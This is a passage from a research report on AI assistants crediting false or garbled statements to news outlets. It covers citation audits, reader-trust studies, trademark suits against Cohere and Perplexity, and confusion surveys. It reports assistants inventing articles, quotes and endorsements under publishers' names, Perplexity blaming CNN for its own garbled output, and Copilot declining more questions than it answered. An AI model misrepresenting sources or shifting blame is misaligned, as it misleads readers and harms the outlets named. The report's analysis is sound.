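Viewers judged the disclosure separately from the image. In 26 of 135 judgements, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the image. For a picture of a world leader that its creator had declared as AI-made, average comfort with the disclosure was 3.53 out of 5 and average trust in the image was 1.73. These figures are rough, because there were only 15 viewers and the images differed in many other ways. But if readers of AI answers separate the two judgements in the same way, some of them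 will reject a false sentence without thinking worse of the outlet named beside it. LeeYouk's viewers did let one judgement affect the other when they looked at a creator's record over time, and 14 of the 15 said the record influenced their trust in the post.

### Whether the outlet loses trust

No published experiment seems to have shown people an AI answer with an error under an outlet's name, let them learn of the error, and then measured their trust in the outlet. The closest studies each leave out at least one of these steps.

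*Full Disclosure, Less Trust* mentions a study in which participants trusted AI-run news outlets less than trained journalists, especially on politics. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. In all of these, the party that lost trust had chosen to use AI. An outlet misquoted by an AI assistant did not make that choice, and readers who know this may sympathise with it.

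Vaccari et al. (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, examine false stories deliberately published under the name of a trusted outlet. Their examples include a fabricated Daily Telegraph headline that Elon Musk shared in August 2024 and Russian copies of Western news sites, including the BBC's. They focus on how the outlet's name affects belief in the false story, but publishers also need to know how the story affects trust in the outlet.

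The most useful comparison is a field experiment at the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper, reported in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. Researchers randomly chose some readers to see material on how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Those readers' concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations and their trust in news fell by 0.1. They also trusted the newspaper itself less. Yet their daily visits to its website rose by 2.5% straight afterwards. Five months later the paper had kept 1.1% more of its subscribers, which cut cancellations by about a third.

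Nobody had shown these readers a mistake under the newspaper's name, so this result can't replace the missing one. It does suggest that a fall in stated trust need not mean lost business. A reader who worries about fakes may trust every outlet slightly less and still value a careful one more. The German readers lost a little trust but came back more often, and Wang's participants didn't become more worried about misinformation in general. Both findings complicate a claim by the EBU's Jean Philip De Tender, quoted by AIB, that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all".

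Another reason to expect little damage from any single error is that readers have to notice a mistake before they blame anyone for it. CNTI's interviewees caught outdated answers because they already knew the subject. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, about 23% of participants rejected a wrong answer that came with an explanation and sources. If the same share of readers rejected a wrong news answer, and 42% of those readers then trusted the outlet less (the BBC's figure), about one reader in ten would lose some trust in it. Both assumptions are crude, and the 42% is probably too high because it comes from a hypothetical question. But someone who uses an assistant every day will see many errors, and small losses could add up.

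This calculation covers only the harm from errors that readers notice. When Gemini listed SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics, a reader who noticed the mistake might have blamed Gemini, and SVT would have lost nothing. But a reader who didn't notice would have believed that SVT had taken sides. That reader has nobody to blame, and may even like SVT better for the opinion. A survey that begins by telling people the answer was wrong can't detect this change in how they see the outlet.

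## Audits of how often AI answers credit the wrong source

In an audit, researchers put a set of questions to one or more AI systems and save the answers with their source labels. People or another language model then compare each answer with the pages it cites, following rules for what counts as an error. Error rates in the audits below range from about 12% to 94%, partly because the assistants differ and partly because the audits use different questions, judges and rules.

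### Asking who published a passage

The simplest way to audit an AI's source credits is to ask it where a passage came from. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism copied a passage from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They asked eight AI search tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the task was meant to be easy, because pasting any passage into Google brought up the original within the first three results.

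The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. DeepSeek credited 115 of its 200 passages to the wrong source. These are clear cases of misattribution by the system, since every passage was genuine and the researchers knew who had published it. Grok's rate is harder to interpret because 154 of its 200 responses cited URLs that led to error pages, sometimes for an article it had identified correctly. The 94% therefore probably includes answers that named the right outlet.

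The tools seldom indicated uncertainty. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but indicated low confidence in only 15 of its 200 responses. Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

Licensing deals did not guarantee accurate credit either. ChatGPT identified only one of ten passages from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner, Hearst, has a content partnership with OpenAI.

The researchers found that the tools were bad at tracing text to its publisher. Their test can't show how often ordinary answers credit the wrong source, because few people paste a paragraph into a chatbot to ask who published it, and the researchers ran each query only once.

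### The broadcasters' audit

The EBU and the BBC ran an audit closer to ordinary use. They chose 30 questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put these questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Some broadcasters added questions about local stories.

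271 journalists rated about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the answer added opinions that readers might credit to the broadcaster. An issue counted as significant if it had a material effect, for example by misleading the reader about the facts. Colleagues then checked whether the evidence supported each significant rating.

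Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue and 31% had a significant sourcing problem. The table breaks the figures down by assistant. The last column covers factual accuracy, excluding errors in direct quotations.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
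| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini was by far the worst of the four assistants at sourcing, but it had the fewest serious factual errors. It gave more than half of all the answers with serious sourcing problems. About 18% of the other three assistants' answers had such problems.

The gap comes partly from how the broadcasters defined a sourcing problem. They counted claims that the cited page didn't support, answers with no link to a specific page, and claims about sources that were false or impossible to check. About 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page, which makes them harder to check but doesn't necessarily mean they credit the wrong source. Evaluators also found that 54% of Gemini's answers used phrases like "according to RTVE and other sources" without a link, or with a link to a different outlet. They found this in no more than 4%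 of any other assistant's answers.

Other figures in the audit come closer to measuring misattribution. Among answers that referred to the broadcaster's own content, 15% contained a significant inaccuracy, including misquotation, and 6% added opinions that readers could mistake for the broadcaster's. In one case, Perplexity credited the Georgian broadcaster GPB with a denial it had not made. Perplexity found nothing on GPB's website about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute".

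The test may have encouraged some of these errors. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's sources where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have said it was doing so when it wasn't. People who ask questions without that request would probably see fewer false credits to a particular outlet. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their sites also lifted the blocks for the test, so assistants may hardly cite them in everyday use. In *Revealed*, the think tank IPPR found that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC. An outlet that an assistant rarely cites will rarely receive a false credit, even if the error rate is high among answers that name it.

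### Checking citations by machine

Journalists told the EBU that checking one answer could take several hours, which limits the size of such audits. Seo and colleagues therefore used a language model to do the checking. They asked ten models from five companies 11,200 questions taken from 28 Stack Exchange question-and-answer communities, on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. Software downloaded the cited pages, and GPT-4o mini scored from 1 to 5 how faithfully each citing sentence reflected its page. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

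The team checked this judge against three human annotators on 200 samples for each kind of judgement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.79 and 0.88. That is good agreement, but a person would still have scored some citations differently.

In most of the 30.6% of citations that failed, the page didn't support the sentence at all. Seo and colleagues describe these sentences as fabricated, but some may still be true. Similarly, most of Gemini's badly sourced answers in the broadcasters' audit contained no serious factual error.

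The judge also rated whether each source was a suitable type for the subject, since a personal blog might do for a question about cooking but not for one about medicine. It rated 27.1% of citations unsuitable, and models that chose suitable sources more often also tended to misrepresent them more often. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the page in 42.3%. Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time but misrepresented 12.3% of its sources. GPT-5's pattern is more harmful to respected organisations because it puts unsupported statements beside the names that readers are most likely to trust.

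Seo and colleagues found that 96% of answers from one Grok model had a citation that failed at least one measure, such as whether the page's purpose matched the question's. In their abstract, they describe this as up to 96% of users meeting at least one misleading citation, but the study included no users. The rate for the best model, Claude Haiku, was 71.3%. Answers with many citations have more chances to fail, so the rate partly reflects how many links a model adds.

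The researchers also call their rates conservative. Their software could retrieve only 58.3% of the addresses, and the missing pages were often on forums, which tend to be poor sources. The researchers therefore probably underestimated the share of unsuitable sources. There is little reason to think they also underestimated misrepresentation, because nothing suggests that models distort forums more often than other websites.

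### Websites that look like local newspapers

A citation can name its source correctly and still mislead readers about who is behind it. Novaknown gives the example of The Alaska Independent, a website registered in May 2026 that covers the state's Senate race. The organisation American Independent Media is behind it. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet, had to explain that it had no connection to the site.

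In September 2026 NewsGuard published an audit of how seven chatbots handled partisan sites. It used election prompts involving twelve sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. Thirteen answers (7.7%) named one of the sites in their text and no other source.

ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2%). That difference is probably real, but with only 24 answers from each chatbot, the order of the five in between could easily be chance. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more often in that period, so this gap needn't mean that the chatbots preferred the left.

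An NPR test the next month had a similar result. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes a network of sites of unknown origin that target important House races. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in 19 responses, about half of those NPR collected. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, claims to report on southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about one Democratic candidate. Google's products avoided promoting the sites.

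The Beacon did publish what ChatGPT credited to it, so the system misattributed nothing. The reader makes the mistake by taking a campaign site for a newspaper. Audits that only check whether pages support claims would pass these answers.

Sometimes a claim is credited to the wrong source before an AI repeats it. In 2025 NewsGuard asked chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a forged report that imitated Digi24, a Romanian outlet. Euronews (2025) reports that six chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated it as fact, and that several linked to sites in a Russian influence network.

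### Whether errors have fallen

The only direct comparison over time in these audits covers about six months. The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. In that round, 51% of 362 answers to the BBC's questions had a significant issue, compared with 37% of 237 in the 2025 audit. The margin of error on this drop of 14 percentage points is about eight points, so there was very likely some improvement.

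The size of the improvement is less certain, because the two rounds differed in other ways. The first used paid versions of at least three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which should have made the second round look worse. But the broadcasters had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so those questions probably included fewer breaking stories, which assistants handle badly. The drop in serious accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance. Sourcing problems fell to between 10% and 15% for Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity, but stayed at about 47% for Gemini.

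Nobody seems to have repeated the broadcasters' audit on models released in the second half of 2026. The EBU was still quoting its October 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Those figures cover GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ChatGPT had already moved to GPT-5 when the EBU published them.

A more recent study by Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The chatbots also cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT, in 35% of answers about foreign policy, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

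Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried errors. If so, people who judge an answer by its footnotes would tend to trust the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Length may explain part of the result, because a long answer with many citations also makes more claims that could be wrong.

Chatbots did better in August 2026, when NPR and NewsGuard tested them on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that they mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It found many accurate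 answers, but also outdated facts and inconsistent attribution to sources. Repeating the questions let Full Fact see answers change from day to day, which the Tow Center's single run could not detect.

Chatbots have probably become better at rejecting well-known falsehoods, but the election tests show that they still choose some sources badly. It is unclear whether the newest models misrepresent the pages they cite less often. Seo and colleagues give some reason not to assume so, since larger models were barely more faithful to their sources than smaller ones from the same company. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku differed by less than one percentage point. Reasoning helped in one case, with Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresenting 18.0% of its sources, compared with 34.1% for its ordinary model.

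Assistants also refuse fewer questions now, which works against any improvement. The refusal rate fell from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5% in the 2025 audit. An assistant that refuses less often will sometimes give a wrong answer where an earlier version would have given none.

### How questions and auditors affect the rate

In the broadcasters' data, the rate of significant issues varied greatly by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. With the same assistants and journalists, an audit of only the six hardest questions would have reported a rate of about 44%, and one of only the six easiest about 15%.

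The EBU preferred stories that most of the broadcasters had covered, and it did not choose questions to provoke errors. Seo and colleagues chose communities where answers need expertise and companies have something to sell, and left out those where questions have a single correct answer, so their rates are weak evidence about simple questions of fact. NewsGuard's prompts involved the partisan sites by design, so its 48.2% does not estimate how often chatbots cite such sites in election answers generally.

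Most of the auditors also have a stake in the result. Public broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work, and the EBU used its report to urge regulators to act. CBC/Radio-Canada, which supplied two of the 22 teams, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. NewsGuard sells source ratings.

The greater risk with the broadcasters' ratings is that they were too strict, because journalists were judging how assistants treated their own newsrooms. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected to an answer that mentioned "positive steps" against climate change, because readers might attribute that value judgement to NOS. Many readers would see no problem with it. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Language and local news coverage could explain much of that range, but so could different rating standards, and the EBU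 didn't publish how often two journalists gave the same answer the same rating. Still, the finding that citations often fail to support the text doesn't depend on publishers' ratings, since Seo's team found the same problem using different questions and an automatic judge.

### What an error rate leaves out

These error rates aren't weighted by how often people see each answer. The broadcasters gave the four assistants equal weight, so Gemini's results raised the average. If nearly everyone in a country used ChatGPT, its 24% sourcing error rate would describe their experience better than the overall 31%. Only 10% of people use chatbots for news, according to a Reuters Institute finding cited by Advanced Television. Many more see the AI summaries above search results, but the EBU left those out because Google often didn't show one for the test questions.

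The rates also don't measure how serious each mistake is. Perplexity wrote that, according to Czech Radio, Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law doesn't regulate it at all. That error could change a couple's plans. An answer about the World Cup with no links can also count as a significant issue, though it would harm almost nobody.

The error rates in these audits do not measure whether anyone believed the errors. The UK government's AI Security Institute concluded that AI models do not yet appear to be driving belief in misinformation, though it also found that they are becoming more persuasive. Both findings are compatible with a high error rate, because people may ignore a wrong answer, already know better, or never ask about the subject.

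Finding out whether readers blame the cited outlet for an error requires evidence from readers. Researchers could combine an audit's figure for the share of answers that misrepresent an outlet with a survey's figure for the share of people who consider the outlet responsible. The broadcasters' 15% is more useful here than their 45%, because the larger figure includes many errors that never involved an outlet's name.

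## Court cases over false statements credited to publishers

Publishers have started asking judges to treat false credits as trademark violations. Their lawsuits could eventually produce the missing evidence about readers, because a trademark case depends on what people are likely to believe about who made or approved a product. No American court seems to have reached that question yet. One judge in New York has let such a claim go forward, and Perplexity is asking judges to throw out others at the same early stage. An English judge found that an AI company had infringed trademarks through its model's output, but that case concerned watermarks on pictures and she decided it without a survey.

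### What a publisher has to prove

A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that shows buyers whose product they are looking at. American publishers sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Trademark infringement in the narrow sense concerns registered marks, while false designation of origin also covers unregistered ones.

Judges in New York apply the same test to both claims. Judge McMahon (2025) explains in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* that the publisher must own a valid mark, and the AI company must have used it in commerce without consent, in a way likely to confuse consumers about the origin or sponsorship of the company's goods.

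Confusion can support a trademark claim if readers think a publisher either produced or endorsed an AI answer. It is not enough that they believe a false sentence or think the publisher should police its name, so the BBC's survey figures on blame would be weak evidence in a trademark case.

A publisher doesn't have to show that most readers are confused. Perplexity's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint* (2026), which responds to a lawsuit by CNN, gives the standard as "an appreciable number of ordinarily prudent purchasers". New York's federal courts weigh eight factors from a 1961 case about the Polaroid trademark. They include the strength of the mark, how similar the two marks are, how closely the products compete, whether the defendant acted in bad faith, and how sophisticated the buyers are. Evidence of actual confusion, which a survey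 can help supply, is only one of the eight.

The AI companies' main defense is nominative fair use, the rule that anyone may use a brand's name to refer to the brand. For example, an eBay seller can advertise a genuine Tiffany ring as a Tiffany ring. Judges consider whether the defendant needed the name to identify the product, whether it used more of the mark than necessary, and whether it did anything to suggest endorsement.

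A claim of dilution by tarnishment doesn't require confusion. It protects a famous mark from associations that harm its reputation, such as a link with shoddy or unsavoury products. But the mark must be close to a household name, and the statute exempts nominative fair use, news reporting and noncommercial uses.

| Claim | Marks it protects | What the publisher must show about the public |
|---|---|---|
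| Trademark infringement | Registered | Likely confusion about source, affiliation or approval |
| False designation of origin | Registered or not | The same |
| Dilution by tarnishment | Famous across the whole country | An association likely to harm the mark's reputation |

Claims of source confusion and tarnishment suit different errors. Gemini's false statement about SVT and Viktor Orbán would mislead readers about what SVT had said, which resembles source confusion, but tarnishment would be hard to show because readers might think no worse of SVT. An obviously garbled quotation fits tarnishment better, because few people would believe it but some might think less of the outlet named beside it.

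### Invented articles in the Cohere case

Cohere is a Canadian company that sells a family of language models called Command, mainly to businesses. In February 2025, fourteen publishers, including the Guardian, Politico, Forbes and the Toronto Star, sued it in New York. They alleged that Command copied or closely paraphrased their articles when it could retrieve web pages, which is mostly a matter for copyright law. The trademark claims concerned its answers when retrieval was off, when it would often invent the whole text of an article a user asked for and present it under the publisher's name.

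Cohere asked the court to dismiss the trademark claims, and in November 2025 McMahon refused.

Cohere had argued that it didn't use the publishers' trademarks in commerce, because customers pay for access to the model, not for individual answers, and only one user sees each answer. The judge replied that the names appeared in a free online trial meant to win paying customers. She also accepted that false credits could divert traffic and subscriptions from publishers, since readers who trust an invented article have less reason to look for the real one. This is plausible, but browsing data show that people seldom follow links from AI answers, so a publisher may struggle to prove how much of its loss came from false credits.

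Cohere also objected that the publishers hadn't identified any real person who was confused. All their examples came from their own investigators. McMahon held that they didn't need to identify one at this stage, because the names in the answers were identical to the registered marks and readers couldn't easily tell that the text was inaccurate. She added that confusion was especially likely because publishers had announced licensing deals with other AI companies. Her point concerns endorsement as much as authorship, since a reader who has heard of such deals may assume that the publisher named in an answer has one.

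Cohere argued nominative fair use, saying it used the names only to identify the article a user had asked for. The publishers replied that by this logic any company could put Chanel's name on handbags Chanel hadn't made. McMahon agreed with the publishers and called their case "a classic passing-off claim", meaning they alleged that Cohere had presented its own product as somebody else's.

She also rejected Cohere's argument that trademark law shouldn't apply to products that communicate ideas. Cohere relied on *Dastar*, a 2003 Supreme Court decision about the opposite practice, selling someone else's content as one's own. So *Dastar* may protect an AI company that copies a newspaper's work without naming the newspaper, but it doesn't protect one that puts the newspaper's name on text it invented.

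The ruling is limited evidence about readers. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they make a plausible case, so the plaintiffs in the Cohere case have not yet had to prove that anyone was confused. McMahon wrote that she was "doubtful" that nominative fair use applied, but left its merits for later. She also set aside earlier cases in which plaintiffs had failed to show an appreciable number of confused consumers, because judges had decided those cases after both sides had exchanged evidence.

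The facts were also the easiest kind for a publisher. Command had allegedly made up entire articles, so there was no real article for the publisher's name to refer to. The bird-flu answer, which linked to a real BBC article, is more like a dealer selling a genuine Chanel bag but misdescribing it. A seller may use a brand's name to describe the brand's product accurately, but McMahon didn't have to decide what happens when a real citation accompanies an inaccurate description, which is the more common error in products that search the web.

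### What publishers say Perplexity did

Most of the later trademark suits are against Perplexity, which always emphasises its sources. The examples in these suits range from omitted paragraphs to invented praise.

Encyclopaedia Britannica (2025) and the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster alleged in a lawsuit that Perplexity attached their names to invented text and left out parts of articles without telling readers. In one of their examples, a user asked for Britannica's article on quantum physics and then for "the exact passages". Perplexity reproduced the sections on quantum mechanics and fundamental forces word for word but skipped those in between, on relativistic mechanics and conservation laws. The publishers gave a similar example involving an article on druids.

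Britannica argues that readers would take the partial copy for the complete article. But Britannica wrote every sentence in it, so readers would be wrong only about whether it was complete. A user who asks for "exact passages" may also expect a selection. A court could still find that presenting a partial copy as the whole misleads people about what Britannica published, but this claim is more of a stretch than the one about invented text.

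The New York Times made the same two allegations in December 2025. When Perplexity (2026) asked the court to dismiss them in April, it pointed out that the newspaper's amended complaint contained only two examples of invented content, neither credited to the Times itself. In one, Perplexity allegedly said that Wirecutter, the Times's product-review site, had praised a product when it hadn't. In the other, it allegedly gave outcomes that weren't in the article it credited to The Athletic, the Times's sports publication.

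The Wirecutter example may be the most damaging in the lawsuits, even though it involves a single opinion. People use a review site for its recommendations and have no obvious reason to doubt a favourable one. If the product disappoints, they may well blame Wirecutter. The example also resembles an ordinary false endorsement, which trademark judges know well.

CNN's *Complaint* (2026), filed in May, includes an example in which a user asked Perplexity for quotations from Mikel Arteta, the manager of the football club Arsenal. Perplexity produced lines such as "I burn every of blood this football to make it better" and credited them to CNN. When the user asked why the quotations looked wrong, Perplexity suggested a bad transcription, a bad machine translation or a copy-editing problem. CNN interprets this as Perplexity blaming CNN.

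The other example concerns affiliation. When asked what its Comet Plus subscription was, Perplexity described a bundle of premium news from outlets "such as CNN". CNN says that subscribers could not get its premium content through Comet Plus.

CNN also alleges that Perplexity's use of its name leads people to think the answers are "factually correct, complete, and authoritative" because CNN is their source or has approved them. The experiments on links support only the claim about trust, but a trademark case depends on whether people think CNN wrote or approved the answer.

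### Perplexity's replies

In both 2026 motions, Perplexity mainly argues that citing a source doesn't suggest any affiliation with it. Its software can't cite a CNN article without using CNN's name, and it uses the name only as a small link after a fact. This argument is strong when the summary is accurate and the link works, because footnotes also name sources without implying their approval. McMahon's ruling doesn't suggest otherwise, since she was dealing with false credits.

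Readers may see the matter differently, though, partly because of Perplexity's own business. In the Times case, Perplexity cites its Publishers' Program, which shares revenue with some outlets, as a sign that it doesn't encourage people to copy news. But a reader who knows about the program has more reason to think that an outlet named under an answer is a partner. Legal argument can't settle whether readers know or care about such deals, and neither side seems to have filed a survey.

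Perplexity also says that its links let people verify its answers. According to Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026), the Times emphasizes an old Perplexity slogan, "skip the links", in its lawsuit. The slogan would make it harder for Perplexity to argue that a sensible user checks the source before deciding who said what.

Perplexity argues that its statement about Comet Plus was true. It had agreed terms with CNN for a partnership from October 2025, so it says it correctly listed CNN among the "launch partners". The two companies later ended the agreement. However, the statement was in the present tense and told users what they would get, so a user who subscribed to read CNN would have been disappointed, whether or not CNN was a partner at launch.

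On the Arteta quotations, Perplexity argues that one glitch can't damage CNN's reputation and that no reasonable user would think CNN was quoting Arteta. It adds that its software told the user that the quotations seemed garbled and didn't show CNN to be incompetent. But the software said this only after the user asked a follow-up question. Somebody who stopped at the first answer would have seen only nonsense attributed to CNN. Some of the chatbot users whom CNTI interviewed assumed that answers faithfully reflected the linked pages, and people like them might conclude that CNN had printed the nonsense. Others would recognise a software fault at once. How many users would react in each way is an empirical question, though Perplexity treats the answer as obvious in its motion.

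Perplexity argues that its case differs from Cohere's because it doesn't use publishers' marks in its advertising. This addresses Judge McMahon's point about Cohere's free trial, but not her other reason for finding use in commerce, which was the diversion of traffic and subscriptions from publishers. CNN alleges the same diversion by Perplexity, and many of Perplexity's users pay for the service.

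Fame is a more serious obstacle. Perplexity argues that Wirecutter, with 3.3 million email subscribers, and The Athletic, with about 12 million subscribers, are known only to people interested in product reviews and sport. Its best authority is Stein's (2025) *Opinion & Order* in the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI, which dismissed some claims and let others proceed. By Perplexity's account, Stein found the allegations of fame inadequate for six of the publisher's marks, including CNET and PCMag, despite millions of monthly visitors. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, stresses that the ruling also confirmed that a dilution claim over AI output can survive a motion to dismiss.

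Dilution may therefore help CNN but not most publishers. A local paper such as the Juneau Independent could hardly claim to be known nationwide. It would have to prove confusion, and it probably has less money for the surveys that would help it do so.

Both the Times and CNN cases are before Judge Loretta Preska. The Times and the Chicago Tribune filed their opposition to Perplexity's motion in May 2026, arguing that the company can't blame users for what its own system writes (Law360, *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, 2025). Perplexity filed its motion against CNN in August, and no ruling on either motion seems to be public. In the Britannica case, before Judge Jennifer Rochon, Perplexity asked in November 2025 to dismiss only one claim, over copying in answers (Law360, *Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*). Its trademark arguments there will presumably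 come later.

Britannica has since brought the same kind of claim against OpenAI over ChatGPT's inventions and omissions. *Citation frustration part II*, a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, suggests that AI companies may find the trademark problem harder to solve than the copyright one. That seems right in one respect, because an AI company can license an article, but the licence wouldn't make an invented quotation genuine.

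### Getty's watermarks in an English court

In the English case, a judge decided the question of confusion without asking any consumers. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty prints its name across preview pictures as a watermark, and Stable Diffusion sometimes produced new images with versions of that watermark. In November 2025, the High Court in London found that Stability could be liable for trademark infringement when watermarks appeared in images that users had requested (Sookman, 2025, *Trademark infringement and AI*).

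English judges assess confusion from the viewpoint of the "average consumer", an imaginary person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Justice Joanna Smith had to decide who that was for Stable Diffusion. Downloading and running the model takes technical skill, but people who use it through Stability's website may know little about how it works. She accepted that some users would take a recognisable watermark to mean there was a commercial link, such as a licence, between the two companies.

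That is a finding of endorsement confusion. It is a reasonable guess, but it is one judge's view of what other people would think. Another judge might suppose that most users of an image generator recognise a distorted watermark as a leftover from training, and without a survey it would be hard to say which judge was right.

The ruling was also narrow, covering particular images from early versions of the model. The judge called her trademark findings "historic and extremely limited in scope" and rejected Getty's separate claim based on the reputation of its marks. Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, but on a copyright question.

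Publishers can take only limited encouragement from the Getty case. A Getty watermark on a picture that Getty never owned doesn't refer readers to anything, whereas a link to CNN usually leads to a CNN page, so an AI company can plausibly say that it is pointing to a source. The nearest equivalent to the watermark is an invented article attributed to a publisher, as in the Cohere case.

### A British rule on crediting publishers

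In January 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed requirements for Google's search services. They would let publishers keep their work out of Google's AI summaries and require Google to take practical steps to credit publishers properly when it does use their work.

The proposal mainly addresses publishers getting too little credit for their reporting, while the lawsuits concern publishers credited with things they never reported. More prominent labels could make false credit more harmful if the errors remain. Trademark law instead gives AI companies a reason to name fewer outlets, since that lowers the risk of crediting one falsely. A requirement to credit publishers "properly" would protect them from both problems only if the word meant that the cited page had to support the AI's sentence.

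## How trademark surveys measure confusion

Justice Smith had to imagine how Stable Diffusion's users would interpret a Getty watermark. American trademark lawyers usually survey the public instead. A researcher shows several hundred people the disputed product, asks who they think made or approved it, and compares their answers with those of people who saw a version without the disputed feature. Sixty years ago, American courts had not settled whether surveys were acceptable evidence. According to *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter of the standard manual on scientific evidence for American judges, some judges now hold it against a plaintiff that could have afforded a survey and didn't run one.

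Most surveys of confusion use one of two formats, Eveready and Squirt, named after the court cases that led to their acceptance. The two formats can produce very different results for the same pair of products.

### The Eveready format

Union Carbide had sold Eveready batteries and flashlights for decades when, in 1969, a company called Ever-Ready began importing lamps and small bulbs under its own name. Union Carbide sued. Interviewers working for its survey expert showed 1,009 people a picture of the lamp and asked, "Who do you think puts out the lamp shown here?" They then asked, "What makes you think so?" and asked people to name "any other products put out by the same concern".

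Only six people named Union Carbide, but another 551 (54.6%) named batteries or other things that Union Carbide made. The trial judge gave the survey little weight. In 1976 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed his decision and counted all 557 people as confused. A buyer can be confused about a product's source without knowing the source's name, so it was enough for people to think the lamp came from the maker of Eveready batteries. The last question mattered because someone who answers "Ever-Ready" to the opening question may only be repeating the label.

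Jerre Swann, a retired trademark lawyer whose history of both formats appeared in The Trademark Reporter (2023), thinks the survey overstated the confusion. In an earlier case, when interviewers asked people what else the maker of Cadillac boats made, they tended to say cars. Eveready dominated batteries in the same way, so the name on the lamp probably prompted many of the "batteries" answers. Swann argues that the judges should have required a control. He also thinks Union Carbide would have won without a survey, because the names were almost identical and nearly everyone knew the battery brand.

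A control would have solved only part of this problem. Showing a second group the same lamp under an unrelated name would have measured how many people say "batteries" about any lamp company. But some people may have said it because the word "Ever-Ready" reminded them of batteries, without believing that the battery company made lamps. The control lamp wouldn't carry that word, so subtracting its score would leave those answers in the total.

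Researchers now usually ask who "makes or puts out" the product, and they often drop the request for other products. These questions measure source confusion. To measure endorsement confusion, many researchers also ask whether the maker is associated with another company or has its approval.

The format suits well-known names, because people see only the newer product and have to think of the older one themselves. If few people know the older name, few will mention it, and the survey will show little confusion however similar the names are. Experts used to restrict the format to brands that come to mind first in their category. Swann now considers that too strict, partly because of an experiment by the survey researcher Hal Poret, in which only 3% of people named Kix when asked to think of cereals, but 25% connected a fictional snack bar called Kixx with Kix. Isaacson and Botner (2021), in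 *When to Conduct an Eveready Survey*, argue that what matters is whether people recognise the name when they see it, which is much easier than recalling it unprompted.

A low Eveready score can therefore mean either that people tell the two names apart or that they have never heard of the older one. Swann suggests using awareness data to distinguish these cases. If 20% of people know a brand and 10% name it in the survey, about half of the people who know it were confused. He would not report 50% as the confusion rate, though, because the legal question concerns buyers in general.

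### The Squirt format

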